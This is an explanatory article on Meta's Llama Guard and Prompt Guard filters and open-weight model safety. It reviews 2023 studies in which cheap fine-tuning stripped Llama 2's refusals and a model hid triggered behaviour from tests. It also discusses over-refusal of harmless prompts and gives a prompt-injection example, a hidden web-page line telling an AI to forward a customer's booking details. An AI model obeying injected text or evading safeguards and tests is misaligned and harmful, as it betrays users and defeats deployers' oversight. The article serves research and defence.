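# Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Meta's system-level approach to safety in open models

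## Open weights, safety tuning and the places a safeguard can sit

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard are safeguard models, separate classifiers that Meta publishes so that developers can check what goes into a large language model and what comes out of it. Meta built them to run alongside Llama, its family of downloadable language models, now in its fourth generation. The chat versions of Llama are trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of a model can remove those refusals with more training, as several research groups showed for Llama 2 in 2023. Meta has since put much of the protection into filters outside the model. How much a separate filter helps depends a good deal on whose computer the model runs on.

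### What a download contains

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights, or parameters. Llama 3.1 came in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, according to Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), a handbook for companies that build on Llama. The code around the weights is short and similar across models. The weights store both a model's knowledge of French and its tendency to refuse certain requests.

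*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Companies and newspapers often call such models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "open-weight" for most of them, because the releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The omission matters little for safety, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to change it. A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot recall the copies of an open one.

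Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In its simplest form each example pairs a prompt $x$ with the response $y$ that the developer wants, and the software measures how improbable the current weights $\theta$ make that response:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower $L$, then repeats the process with the next examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model this way to get better summaries of contracts. Meta's guide recommends fine-tuning for such tasks and notes that it takes only limited data and resources.

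Safety tuning applies the same kind of update to harmful requests, and Meta's guide describes several ways of doing it. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or label examples of safe and helpful responses, and the model trains on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Another language model can rank the responses instead of the annotators. In context distillation, developers put a sentence telling the model to be a safe and responsible assistant in front of a hostile prompt, collect the more careful answers that result, and fine-tune the model on those answers so that it later behaves as if the sentence were there.

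Safety tuning shifts the model's probabilities so that, after a request for a scam letter, the tokens that begin a refusal are likely and the tokens that begin the letter are unlikely. The model has no list of banned topics to consult, so the boundary is blurry. Meta's guide gives the example of a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme operates when the policy forbids helping with scams. A refusal is arguably the safest reply and also the least useful, and a model that refuses more scammers will also refuse more people who want to protect themselves from identity theft.

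Refusals are also stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further fine-tuning can change them, and the knowledge behind a refused answer probably survives. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who hold that fine-tuning typically learns a minimal "wrapper" on top of capabilities that stay in place, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. If they are right, safety tuning mostly makes a model less likely to write harmful content and removes little of its ability to do so.

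### One request on its way through a product

Suppose an airline runs a customer chat assistant, and a user asks it to write a text message that appears to come from a bank and asks for the recipient's PIN. The airline is the deployer, meaning that it builds the product on a model and decides which filters run with it. If the airline uses a closed service, it sends each message to the developer's servers and receives a response, but never holds the weights. If it uses an open-weight model such as Llama, it downloads the weights and runs the model on machines it chooses.

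The message reaches an input filter first. Software passes the text to a safeguard model, such as Llama Guard, which labels it. If the label is "unsafe", the software blocks the message and shows a stock reply. Cruder filters use fixed rules or hard-coded answers. In a closed service, the developer often runs the filter on its own servers, ahead of the model, where neither the airline nor the customer can remove it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer place a filter between the customer and the model. The airline decides whether to run one and which content policy to enforce, and it can switch the filter off later if customers complain about wrongly blocked questions.

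If the message passes, the software joins it to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the deployer writes and the customer normally doesn't see. The airline's might tell the assistant to discuss only flights and bookings. The model then processes the two as one stretch of text, and its safety tuning may make it refuse. In a closed service the airline writes the system prompt but the developer keeps the weights, whereas with an open model the airline controls both and may well fine-tune the model on its old customer emails. Tse and colleagues warn that this can weaken the safety tuning even when the examples are harmless and nobody intends harm.

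The response, if there is one, goes through an output filter before the customer sees it. Meta's guide describes blocklists of forbidden phrases, which are easy to build but imprecise, since a word that is sexually suggestive in one context is a medical term in another. Classifiers that judge meaning work better but take more effort. According to its model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 can filter inputs, outputs or both. As with the input filter, the developer controls the output filter in a closed service, and the airline controls it once it runs the model itself. Both filters sit outside the weights, so changing the weights does not affect them. If the airline's fine-tuning has eroded the model's refusals, the fake bank message still has to get past the output filter, provided the airline runs one.

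The last place a safeguard can sit is in usage records, since fifty messages from one account may reveal misuse that a single message would not. Casper and colleagues describe how developers of closed models can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and enforce their terms of use. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), on the closed model behind the Meta AI assistant, lists monitoring of users' long-term behaviour and measures against persistent misuse alongside the model's refusals. With open weights, the airline can still keep logs and ban an account, but Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can no longer observe deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. Anyone who uses Llama 3 still agrees by contract to Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. This may give Meta grounds to act against a violator it hears about,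 but it does not stop a program from running.

A closed developer that discovers a flaw can patch the model for every customer at once or withdraw it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, written for the company's open-weight models, says that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and OpenAI could no longer add protections or revoke access. The card also says that businesses may need to rebuild the protections that OpenAI runs around its hosted models. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because others would build the systems.

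Meta's guide uses "model-level safety" for data preparation and tuning, and "system-level safety" for the protections around the model in a particular product. System-level safety is also the broader view that the whole deployed product, including its filters, is what should be secured and measured. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, summarises Meta's position in *Trust and Safety at Meta* by calling protection at the model level "important, but not sufficient." According to a clause in Meta's Llama 4 model card, copied by the tracking site ConductAtlas, the models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and developers should add safeguards such as Llama Guard and Prompt Guard.

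Measuring the whole system is straightforward for a closed product. The Muse Spark report runs some of its tests on the model alone and others on Meta AI as users meet it. A downloadable model has no single system to test, because each deployer has its own and some copies run with no system around them.

### Jailbreaks, tampering and prompt injection

The customer who wanted the fake bank message can try a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety tuning. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the next customer gets the same model. Open and closed models are both vulnerable, but each of the airline's layers may stop the attempt. The input filter may detect the jailbreak, and if it doesn't, the output filter may still detect a phishing message in the model's reply.

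Tampering changes the weights, or the model's internal workings while it runs, in a way that stops the safety tuning from working. It includes both careless fine-tuning, like the airline's, and deliberate efforts to remove refusals. Users can then get unsafe answers with a plain request instead of a clever prompt, and the change lasts for as long as anyone uses that copy. Tampering generally requires access to the weights, though Casper and colleagues note that some researchers have done it through fine-tuning services that closed developers sell.

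The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The methods it lists include undoing the safety tuning and removing code meant to prevent harmful uses. Unlike undoing the tuning, removing a filter from a program leaves the weights unchanged and requires no machine learning. Casper and colleagues consider it trivial for anyone with access to the model, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Whoever runs the software chooses which parts of it to run, so this claim hardly needs experimental support.

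In prompt injection, instructions in text that the model reads override what its user or deployer asked for, and the harm falls on them instead. Suppose the airline's assistant can read web pages, and a hotel's page contains a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the customer's booking details to a stranger. The customer has asked for nothing harmful, and the attacker may never have opened the airline's app. Refusal training for harmful topics does little here, because forwarding a booking is not a harmful topic.

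Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. He had named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. His definition, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, limits prompt injection to attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training.

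Not everyone follows Willison's usage. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of security threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. Meta's usage is inconsistent. Its 2024 guide describes prompt injection as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which Willison would call a jailbreak. The guide also presents Prompt Guard as a safeguard against "prompt injection attacks" in one place and as a detector of jailbreak attempts in another. Meta's current page on these tools, *Llama Protections*, is closer to Willison's usage. It describes attacks on applications and tests of whether a model can tell which part of its input is untrusted. A claim that Prompt Guard catches some share of "prompt injections" therefore means little unless the reader knows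 which kind of attack the testers used.

### The outside user, the deployer and the weight-holder

Judging any of these safeguards means considering the outside user, the deployer and the weight-holder. The outside user reaches a model only through someone else's product and can only send it text. That is enough for a jailbreak, but the text has to get past any filters in the product. The deployer decides whether to include those filters. Most deployers are not hostile, but they can be careless, and they can tamper with the safeguards by accident. The weight-holder has a copy of the weights and runs the model on hardware they control, with or without filters.

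The roles of weight-holder and deployer overlap. An airline that runs Llama on its own servers has both, but it also has customers and a reputation to lose, which gives it some reason to leave the filters on. A private person who wants phishing messages has no such reason. That person does not need to know how to tamper with a model either, since, as Tse and colleagues observe, somebody who has modified one can pass the result to any number of others.

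It is less clear how many people could modify a released model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that making one behave in ways its developer did not intend takes little expertise or money. Tse and colleagues expect this to be harder with frontier models, because just running the largest ones takes substantial computing power and skill. They think the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Both views could be right, since the largest Llama 3.1 model has about fifty times as many weights as the smallest, which can run on a good laptop.

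## 2023: Llama 2's safety tuning and the studies that removed it

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as base models and chat models. The base models had only learned to continue text. The chat models, named Llama 2-Chat, were trained further to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download either kind in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Touvron, Martin and colleagues explained in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, that the company had also trained a version with 34 billion weights but held it back because there had not been enough time to test it for safety.

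### What Meta trained into the chat models

Touvron and colleagues at Meta deliberately left Llama 2's training text unfiltered, including the roughly 0.2% of documents that an automatic classifier rated as probably toxic. They did so because a model trained on hate speech is more useful for detecting it, and because aggressive filtering can accidentally remove text about particular groups of people. Models trained on unfiltered text also seemed to need fewer examples during safety tuning. However, the base models were not fit for the public to use directly. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful language, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time. Tuning reduced this to 0.01% in the chat version.

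For the safety tuning, annotators first wrote prompts that might draw a bad answer out of the model, on subjects from theft to eating disorders to medical advice. They disguised some of the prompts with role play, misspellings or false premises, then wrote a safe answer to each one. After a few thousand examples, the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators', and Meta switched to reinforcement learning, with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

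In one of the paper's examples, a user requests a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote it in the voice of a traveller who had just been robbed. After reinforcement learning, the model refused and explained why. To test the effect of the safety data, Touvron and colleagues trained six variants on different amounts of it, from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples. The worst answers became rarer as the share of safety data rose, while average helpfulness stayed flat.

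Safety tuning made the model refuse some harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but the rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had written to sound alarming, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Context distillation improved bad answers but could make good ones vague and preachy, so Meta used it only where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher.

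More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside specialists, then spent several months trying to make the models produce unsafe responses. Meta tracked how many successful prompts each tester found per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45, or from one success roughly every half hour to one every two and a quarter hours. This rate is a useful way to think about safety tuning because it measures how many hours of skilled work a jailbreak takes.

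Meta's main evaluation used roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, about a third of them multi-turn conversations. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Every size of Llama 2-Chat had a low violation rate, comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and the open models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. However, Touvron and colleagues warned that the content standards behind the scores probably favoured Meta's own models, and Falcon did well partly because its answers were only a sentence or two long. The evaluation also covered only hostile prompts and only models with their developers' original weights.

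### What Meta asked of developers

Touvron and colleagues accepted that some people would want to misuse the models, for example for misinformation, bioterrorism or cybercrime. Their main technical response was more tuning, to make the models avoid such topics and to reduce any ability to help with them. They also tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings marginal. They argued that releasing the weights would let outside researchers help make the models safer and spare small companies the cost of training their own.

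At launch Meta offered no chat service built on Llama 2. A spokesperson said researchers and organisations "would have to build their own interface on top of the model" (AIwire, 2023). In the first Llama 2 edition of its *Responsible Use Guide*, published the same month, Meta asked these deployers to choose a use and assess its risks, fine-tune the model for that use, put safeguards on inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report bad answers.

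Meta recommended filters because, it wrote, developers should expect that safeguards created by tuning "will not have perfect performance and may be subverted." The passage is about what users type, so Meta seems to have been thinking of jailbreaks, not people who change the weights. Meta also told developers to make sure their filters worked in every language spoken where the product was available.

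Developers had to find most of the filters themselves. Meta published sample code for basic checks, and the guide listed the content filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a public list of offensive words, and a sensitive-topic classifier from a chatbot research project. Meta released its first safeguard model made for Llama in December, as part of a project called Purple Llama.

The guide made recommendations, and Meta let companies decide which to adopt based on local law and their own procedures. The licence was stricter about uses, prohibiting those listed in an acceptable use policy, and Meta set up an email address for reporting violations. Under the licence, Meta supplied the models "as is", and users took on the risk and were "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using or redistributing them.

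### The studies of October 2023

Three months after Llama 2's release, four papers reported that further training could weaken its refusals. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a hundred examples and an hour on a single graphics processor were enough to make eight chat models from five organisations, including the two smaller Llama 2 models, produce harmful content while staying useful for ordinary questions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) raised the share of harmful requests that drew the worst possible score from 0.3% to 80% for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. For OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, they raised it from 1.8% to 89% for less than 20 cents.

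In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics processor and less than $200 to reduce the largest chat model's refusal rate to about 1% on two tests, while preserving its general abilities. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported that they had cheaply removed the safety tuning of the 13-billion-parameter model. They granted that Meta had achieved a very low violation rate, but argued that it had failed to address a critical threat that arises once attackers have the weights.

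The percentages are not directly comparable with one another or with Meta's own. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, whereas Meta's human raters also counted mild violations. Still, the effects are so large that the choice of measure hardly matters. Meta had spent months and employed hundreds of testers to make jailbreaks take longer to find, but anyone with the weights could remove the refusals altogether in less time than a tester had needed to find one jailbreak. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety tuning makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model."

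Qi and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that closed models had the same weakness. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, and its checks on customers' training data did not stop the experiment. The researchers told OpenAI before they published. OpenAI could still add checks to its service, whereas Meta could not recall the copies of Llama 2. Meta had also released the base models, which had never been trained to refuse requests. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that base models are worse at following instructions and so less convenient to misuse.

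### When the fine-tuning is well meant

Qi and colleagues also ran an experiment with no attacker, which is the part of their paper that matters most to an honest deployer. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary data that a company might use to make an assistant more helpful. They used two popular public datasets of everyday instructions with good responses and, for Llama 2 only, a dataset of questions and answers about images. For the Llama 2 models, they made one pass through the data with the officially recommended settings.

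The researchers gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score.

| Fine-tuning material | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before | after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions, first collection | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
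| Everyday instructions, second collection | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Questions about images | 0% | 18.8% | not tested | not tested |

In the first row, Llama 2 went from one such answer in 330 to 53. The starting figures differ slightly because each collection came with its own system prompt, but the researchers used the same prompt before and after, so the prompt cannot have caused the rise. About 16% of the harmful requests now got the worst score, far below the 80% that deliberate tampering produced. That is still a large change for a deployer who did not intend to alter the refusals and had no obvious sign that they had changed.

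Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on new material overwrites what it learned earlier. The other is that helpfulness and caution may be in tension, so a model trained only to be helpful becomes more likely to comply with any request. The damage also varied by category, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker ones in both models and with all the collections. A deployer who tested a fine-tuned model only for hate speech might therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. Training more aggressively than the official settings recommend generally weakened safety further.

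Some of the damage can come from harmful examples in supposedly ordinary training data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that the training data of LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text, contained such examples. Retraining the model without them restored only part of its safety, so cleaning the data is worth doing but did not solve the problem in that case.

These findings complicate the advice in Meta's guide. Meta encouraged deployers to fine-tune and wrote that doing so "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations." That is true if the deployer includes examples of refusals, but an airline that fine-tunes on its old customer emails will have few of those. Meta also told developers to check the fine-tuned model against safety benchmarks, and a company that did so would probably have noticed the drop in safety. The danger is greatest for a company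 that assumes the fine-tuned model is still as safe as the one it downloaded. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring app for schoolchildren and argue that its maker should invest as much in safety as the original developer did.

As one remedy, Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the ordinary material. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first collection, adding between 250 and 1,000 examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 500. Another remedy is to test every fine-tuned model before release. This works better with honest deployers than hostile ones, since the researchers also produced a model that scored 4.2% on a standard test and 63.3% when they triggered its hidden behaviour.

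The Llama 2 figures in the table are for the model's own answers, with no safeguard model checking them. An output filter could have caught some of the 53 bad answers. Accidental damage of this kind is perhaps the best argument for the filters that Meta's guide recommended, because the person who causes it also wants the filter to work.

It was unclear who should be responsible for the harm if nobody caught it. Meta's licence assigned the risk to the user. Qi and colleagues doubted that anyone would be liable under the law at the time, and thought a deployer's fine-tuning might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm.

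### How much harm followed

The four papers make a strong case that Llama 2's refusals were shallow and cheap to remove, but they provide much less evidence about the real-world consequences. Qi and colleagues describe their assessment of harm as "somewhat conceptual" because it checks for inappropriate content but not how realistic, practical or serious the harm would be. They leave that question to experts in each field.

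A test built on usage policies counts a campaign leaflet and a piece of malware as equal violations. In Meta's own evaluation, Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations in the category of unqualified advice, and Touvron and colleagues attributed some of them to a missing disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". A jump from 0.3% to 80% on a list of prohibited requests is good evidence that the model has largely stopped refusing, but it doesn't measure how many people will be hurt.

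A model without refusals can still only help as far as its knowledge allows, and Llama 2 was some way behind the best closed models of its day. Touvron and colleagues report that the largest base model solved 29.9% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, against 67.0% for GPT-4. Together with the marginal findings on weapons, this suggests that an unrestricted Llama 2 was of limited use for the gravest kinds of misuse, though it could surely write a convincing scam email. Removing the same kind of tuning could matter much more in a more capable model whose developer relied on it. Lermen and colleagues concluded that anyone deciding whether to release weights should assess what fine-tuning could do to them.

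Some critics have since argued that the harm did occur. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* repeats the $200 figure, asserts that people have used Meta's models for a wide range of illegal activities, and cites Indiana University research on the dark web. Such evidence can show that misuse happens, but showing that cheap tampering caused it would also require knowing what the same people would have done with another model or with none.

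### Meta's public position

A search found no public reply from Meta to the four papers. At least one person at the company knew of the work, since Qi and colleagues thank an employee in Meta's generative AI group for comments on their draft.

Meta published a long statement on AI safety that autumn, at the request of the British government, which was about to host an international summit on the subject. The online policy archive AGORA, in its entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)*, dates the statement to 20 October, after the papers by Yang and Qi and their colleagues had appeared. Meta described Llama 2's safety tuning, the guide, the licence and a public event in August at which more than 2,500 hackers had tested models from several companies. It presented fine-tuning as a way for developers to make Llama 2 safer.

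Meta also argued in the statement that thousands of outside contributors help find risks in open systems faster and work on reducing them. The October papers fit the claim about finding risks fairly well, since outsiders found and published a serious weakness within three months. The claim about reducing risks is harder to apply, because any improvement would reach only future models and the deployers who chose to adopt it.

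Meta's interest in layered safeguards predates all four papers. The July guide recommended them, and in *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a report from September 2023, Meta described the many layers of a product where developers, including Meta itself, could add protections.

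## December 2023: Purple Llama and the first Llama Guard

On 7 December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, an umbrella project for safety tools that any developer could download and use with open models. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it and a purple team does both. The launch blog post, *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), announces the release of a safeguard model called Llama Guard and a set of tests called CyberSecEval.

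CyberSecEval measures how often a language model suggests insecure code and how often it complies with requests to help with cyberattacks. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the models suggested vulnerable code in 30% of test cases and complied with 53% of the attack requests. The models with more coding ability did worse on both measures.

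In the announcement, Meta repeated the July guide's advice to filter inputs and outputs, and offered Llama Guard as a ready-made way to do so. Meta also wrote that the cybersecurity tests would help with risks named in the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that summer. More generally, it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers. By then, people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times.

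Meta named many partners in the announcement, including AMD, Amazon's and Google's cloud services, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI and the newly formed AI Alliance. It wrote that it looked forward to working with them to improve the tools and make them available, but did not say what each would contribute. Meta also planned to add the tests to existing public benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM.

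Meta promised permissive licences that would allow both research and commercial use, but Llama Guard's terms were slightly more restrictive. The model's download page, Meta's *LlamaGuard-7b*, lists it under the Llama 2 licence, which forbids using the licensed material or its output to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family.

### Did the fine-tuning studies prompt it?

There is little evidence beyond the timing that Purple Llama was a reply to the October papers. Gade and colleagues submitted theirs on 31 October, 37 days before the launch, and at least one person in Meta's generative AI group had commented on a draft of the paper by Qi and colleagues.

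Meta did not mention the removal of safety tuning in the announcement. In *Llama Guard*, Meta's paper on the model, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) cite none of the four studies and give a different motive. They start from the July guide's advice on filters and ask what a developer could use to follow it. They considered services that companies had built to moderate online content, such as the Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure filter. They found these unsuitable because none treated a user's request and an AI's answer as separate problems, and each enforced one fixed policy. Developers also could not retrain the services, which were available only over the internet, and the models behind them were small.

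Anyone following the July guide would have run into these problems, since Azure's filter was the first item on the guide's list of resources. Meta was also filtering its own products before the October papers came out, and its September report has a section on classifiers that detect unsafe inputs and outputs. To build Llama Guard, Meta's staff labelled about 14,000 pairs of prompts and responses, trained and tested the model, and had outside contractors try to misuse it. Nine weeks might have been enough for this work, but Meta seems more likely to have started before the papers came out.

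Meta was also under other pressure. A month before the launch, New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a blog post from a Washington think tank, said that the guide placed "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and was too vague to help even the well-intentioned ones. A downloadable filter addresses this complaint much more directly than it addresses a paper about changing weights. But the post's earlier date does not show that it influenced Meta, either.

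Meta's silence about the studies is weak evidence that it didn't build Llama Guard with tampering in mind, because companies rarely credit their critics in a launch post. The design of Llama Guard is better evidence. If Meta had tampering in mind, one would expect a test on answers from a model whose refusals had been removed, but Inan and colleagues report no such test. Llama Guard's risk categories also don't match the weak areas that Qi and colleagues had found. None of them names malware, fraud or political campaigning, although the category for criminal planning would presumably cover some fraud.

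Purple Llama most likely carried out a plan that Meta had sketched in July. The October papers may have made it more urgent, but nothing public shows that they did. Llama Guard could only help people who chose to run it, and Transformer later dismissed Meta's "safety layer" as "an optional download you have to manually install."

### A classifier with a written policy

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta made by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 base model, with 7 billion weights, to judge conversations instead of continuing them. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest size to keep running costs low, but a deployer whose chat model also has 7 billion weights still has to run a second model of the same size.

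For every check, the deployer's software assembles a four-part prompt for Llama Guard. The first part is an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is a numbered list of categories, with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe in each. The third is the conversation, and the fourth specifies the format of the answer. Llama Guard has to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the content is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

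The policy is therefore part of the input, which is the main difference from the older moderation services. Meta supplied a policy with six categories. The table also shows how many labelled examples Meta collected for each category.

| Category | What counts as unsafe | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Help or encouragement for violence; slurs and calls for discrimination | 1,750 | 1,909 |
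| Sexual content | Erotic text; encouragement of specific sex acts | 283 | 347 |
| Criminal planning | Help with crimes outside the other categories, such as arson or theft | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Help with illegally getting, making or using weapons, including biological and chemical ones | 166 | 222 |
| Regulated substances | Help with illegally making, passing on or using drugs, alcohol or tobacco | 566 | 581 |
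| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement or methods; replies to a person at risk that lack links to health resources | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | None of the above | 7,228 | 6,550 |

Inan and colleagues call this a sample taxonomy, and Meta says on the download page that it does not necessarily reflect the company's internal policies. The taxonomy is narrower than Llama 2's safety tuning, which also covered unqualified medical, legal and financial advice, and narrower than the Llama 2 licence, which prohibits spam, defamation and disinformation.

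Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat checking prompts and checking responses as separate tasks. Users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly provide them, so the same topic can call for different judgments. For example, when someone tells an assistant that they intend to hurt themselves, any reply without links to health resources is unsafe under the self-harm policy, "even if entirely supportive". Llama Guard uses the same weights for both tasks, and changing a few words in the instruction switches between them.

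### The training data

The prompts came from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. Meta kept only the first human message in each conversation and had one of its internal Llama models write new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. According to Meta's download page, the team used jailbreaks to get the harmful responses and also added prompts from in-house testing.

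Meta's in-house red team gave each pair four labels: whether the prompt was safe, whether the response was safe, and which category each belonged to. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs. Inan and colleagues used a random three quarters of them for training, or about 10,500, and kept the rest for testing. (The download page gives about 13,000 training examples, which is closer to the size of the whole set.)

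The counts in the table show why a filter on prompts is not enough. Meta's red team labelled 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses unsafe, so at least 678 pairs combined a safe prompt with an unsafe response. The true number must be higher, because some unsafe prompts drew a refusal that counted as safe. The data is also uneven. Criminal planning accounts for well over half of the unsafe prompts, while self-harm has 89, of which only about 22 would have gone into the test set.

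The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the four-part text as the prompt and the verdict as the desired response. It took 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, on one machine with eight GPUs.

A model trained only in this way might memorise the six categories and ignore the policy in its prompt. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues deleted random categories that the conversation did not violate from some examples and left the verdict unchanged. In others, they deleted every category that the conversation did violate and changed the verdict to "safe". A request for help with a burglary was therefore labelled safe if the policy had no rule against planning crimes. They also shuffled the category numbers between examples so that the model could not learn to associate a number with a fixed category.

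### From a conversation to a decision

Meta chose the words "safe" and "unsafe" because each is a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary. The first token of the answer therefore settles the verdict, and the probability that Llama Guard gives to "unsafe" at that point can serve as a score. If $g$ is the policy, $r$ is the role to check and $c$ is the conversation, the score is

$$s = p_\phi(\text{unsafe} \mid g, r, c)$$

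where $\phi$ stands for Llama Guard's weights. The deployer picks a threshold $\tau$ and blocks the message if $s \ge \tau$.

Inan and colleagues illustrate the two tasks with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from the zoo. The verdicts below are theirs, but the probabilities are invented. Suppose the deployer has set the threshold at 0.5. The software first runs Llama Guard on the user's message, and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06, so the question goes through to the chat model. The software then runs Llama Guard again with the instruction to classify the assistant's answer. This time "unsafe" gets 0.91, so the software blocks the answer. The second line of Llama Guard's output contains the code O3, for criminal planning.

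The same answer would have reached the user at a threshold of 0.95, while at 0.05 the software would have blocked the question itself, along with many other odd but innocent ones. A children's tutoring app would probably want a low threshold and a tool for crime novelists a higher one. The deployer can also change the result by editing the policy. Deleting the criminal planning category should lower the zoo answer's score to well below 0.5, because Meta trained the model to ignore violations that the policy doesn't list.

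### First results

A filter's precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe messages that it flags. Inan and colleagues measured a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 86.4% on Meta's own test prompts at a threshold of 0.5, so Llama Guard missed about one unsafe prompt in seven.

The Llama Guard paper does not give a false positive rate, but its figures imply one if the test set has the same mix of safe and unsafe prompts as the full dataset. Out of 1,000 prompts, about 484 would be unsafe, and Llama Guard would flag 418 of them. At 88.0% precision, it would also flag 57 of the 516 safe prompts, or 11%.

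Suppose an airline's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful (both numbers are made up). At the error rates measured on Meta's data, Llama Guard would catch 86 of the harmful messages and block nearly 1,100 harmless ones, which would be a lot for a real product. The actual number of harmless messages blocked would probably be much lower, because nearly half the prompts in Meta's data were unsafe and many of the safe ones were presumably borderline, whereas most messages to an airline are about routine matters such as luggage. A deployer would still need to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

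Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. As it falls, the filter catches more unsafe messages but usually also flags more safe ones. Inan and colleagues therefore mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which covers all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier that guesses at random scores about the share of unsafe messages in the test, which would be roughly 0.48 for Meta's own prompts. Because this baseline differs from one test to another, only scores in the same column of the table below are comparable.

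| | Meta's test, prompts | Meta's test, responses | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

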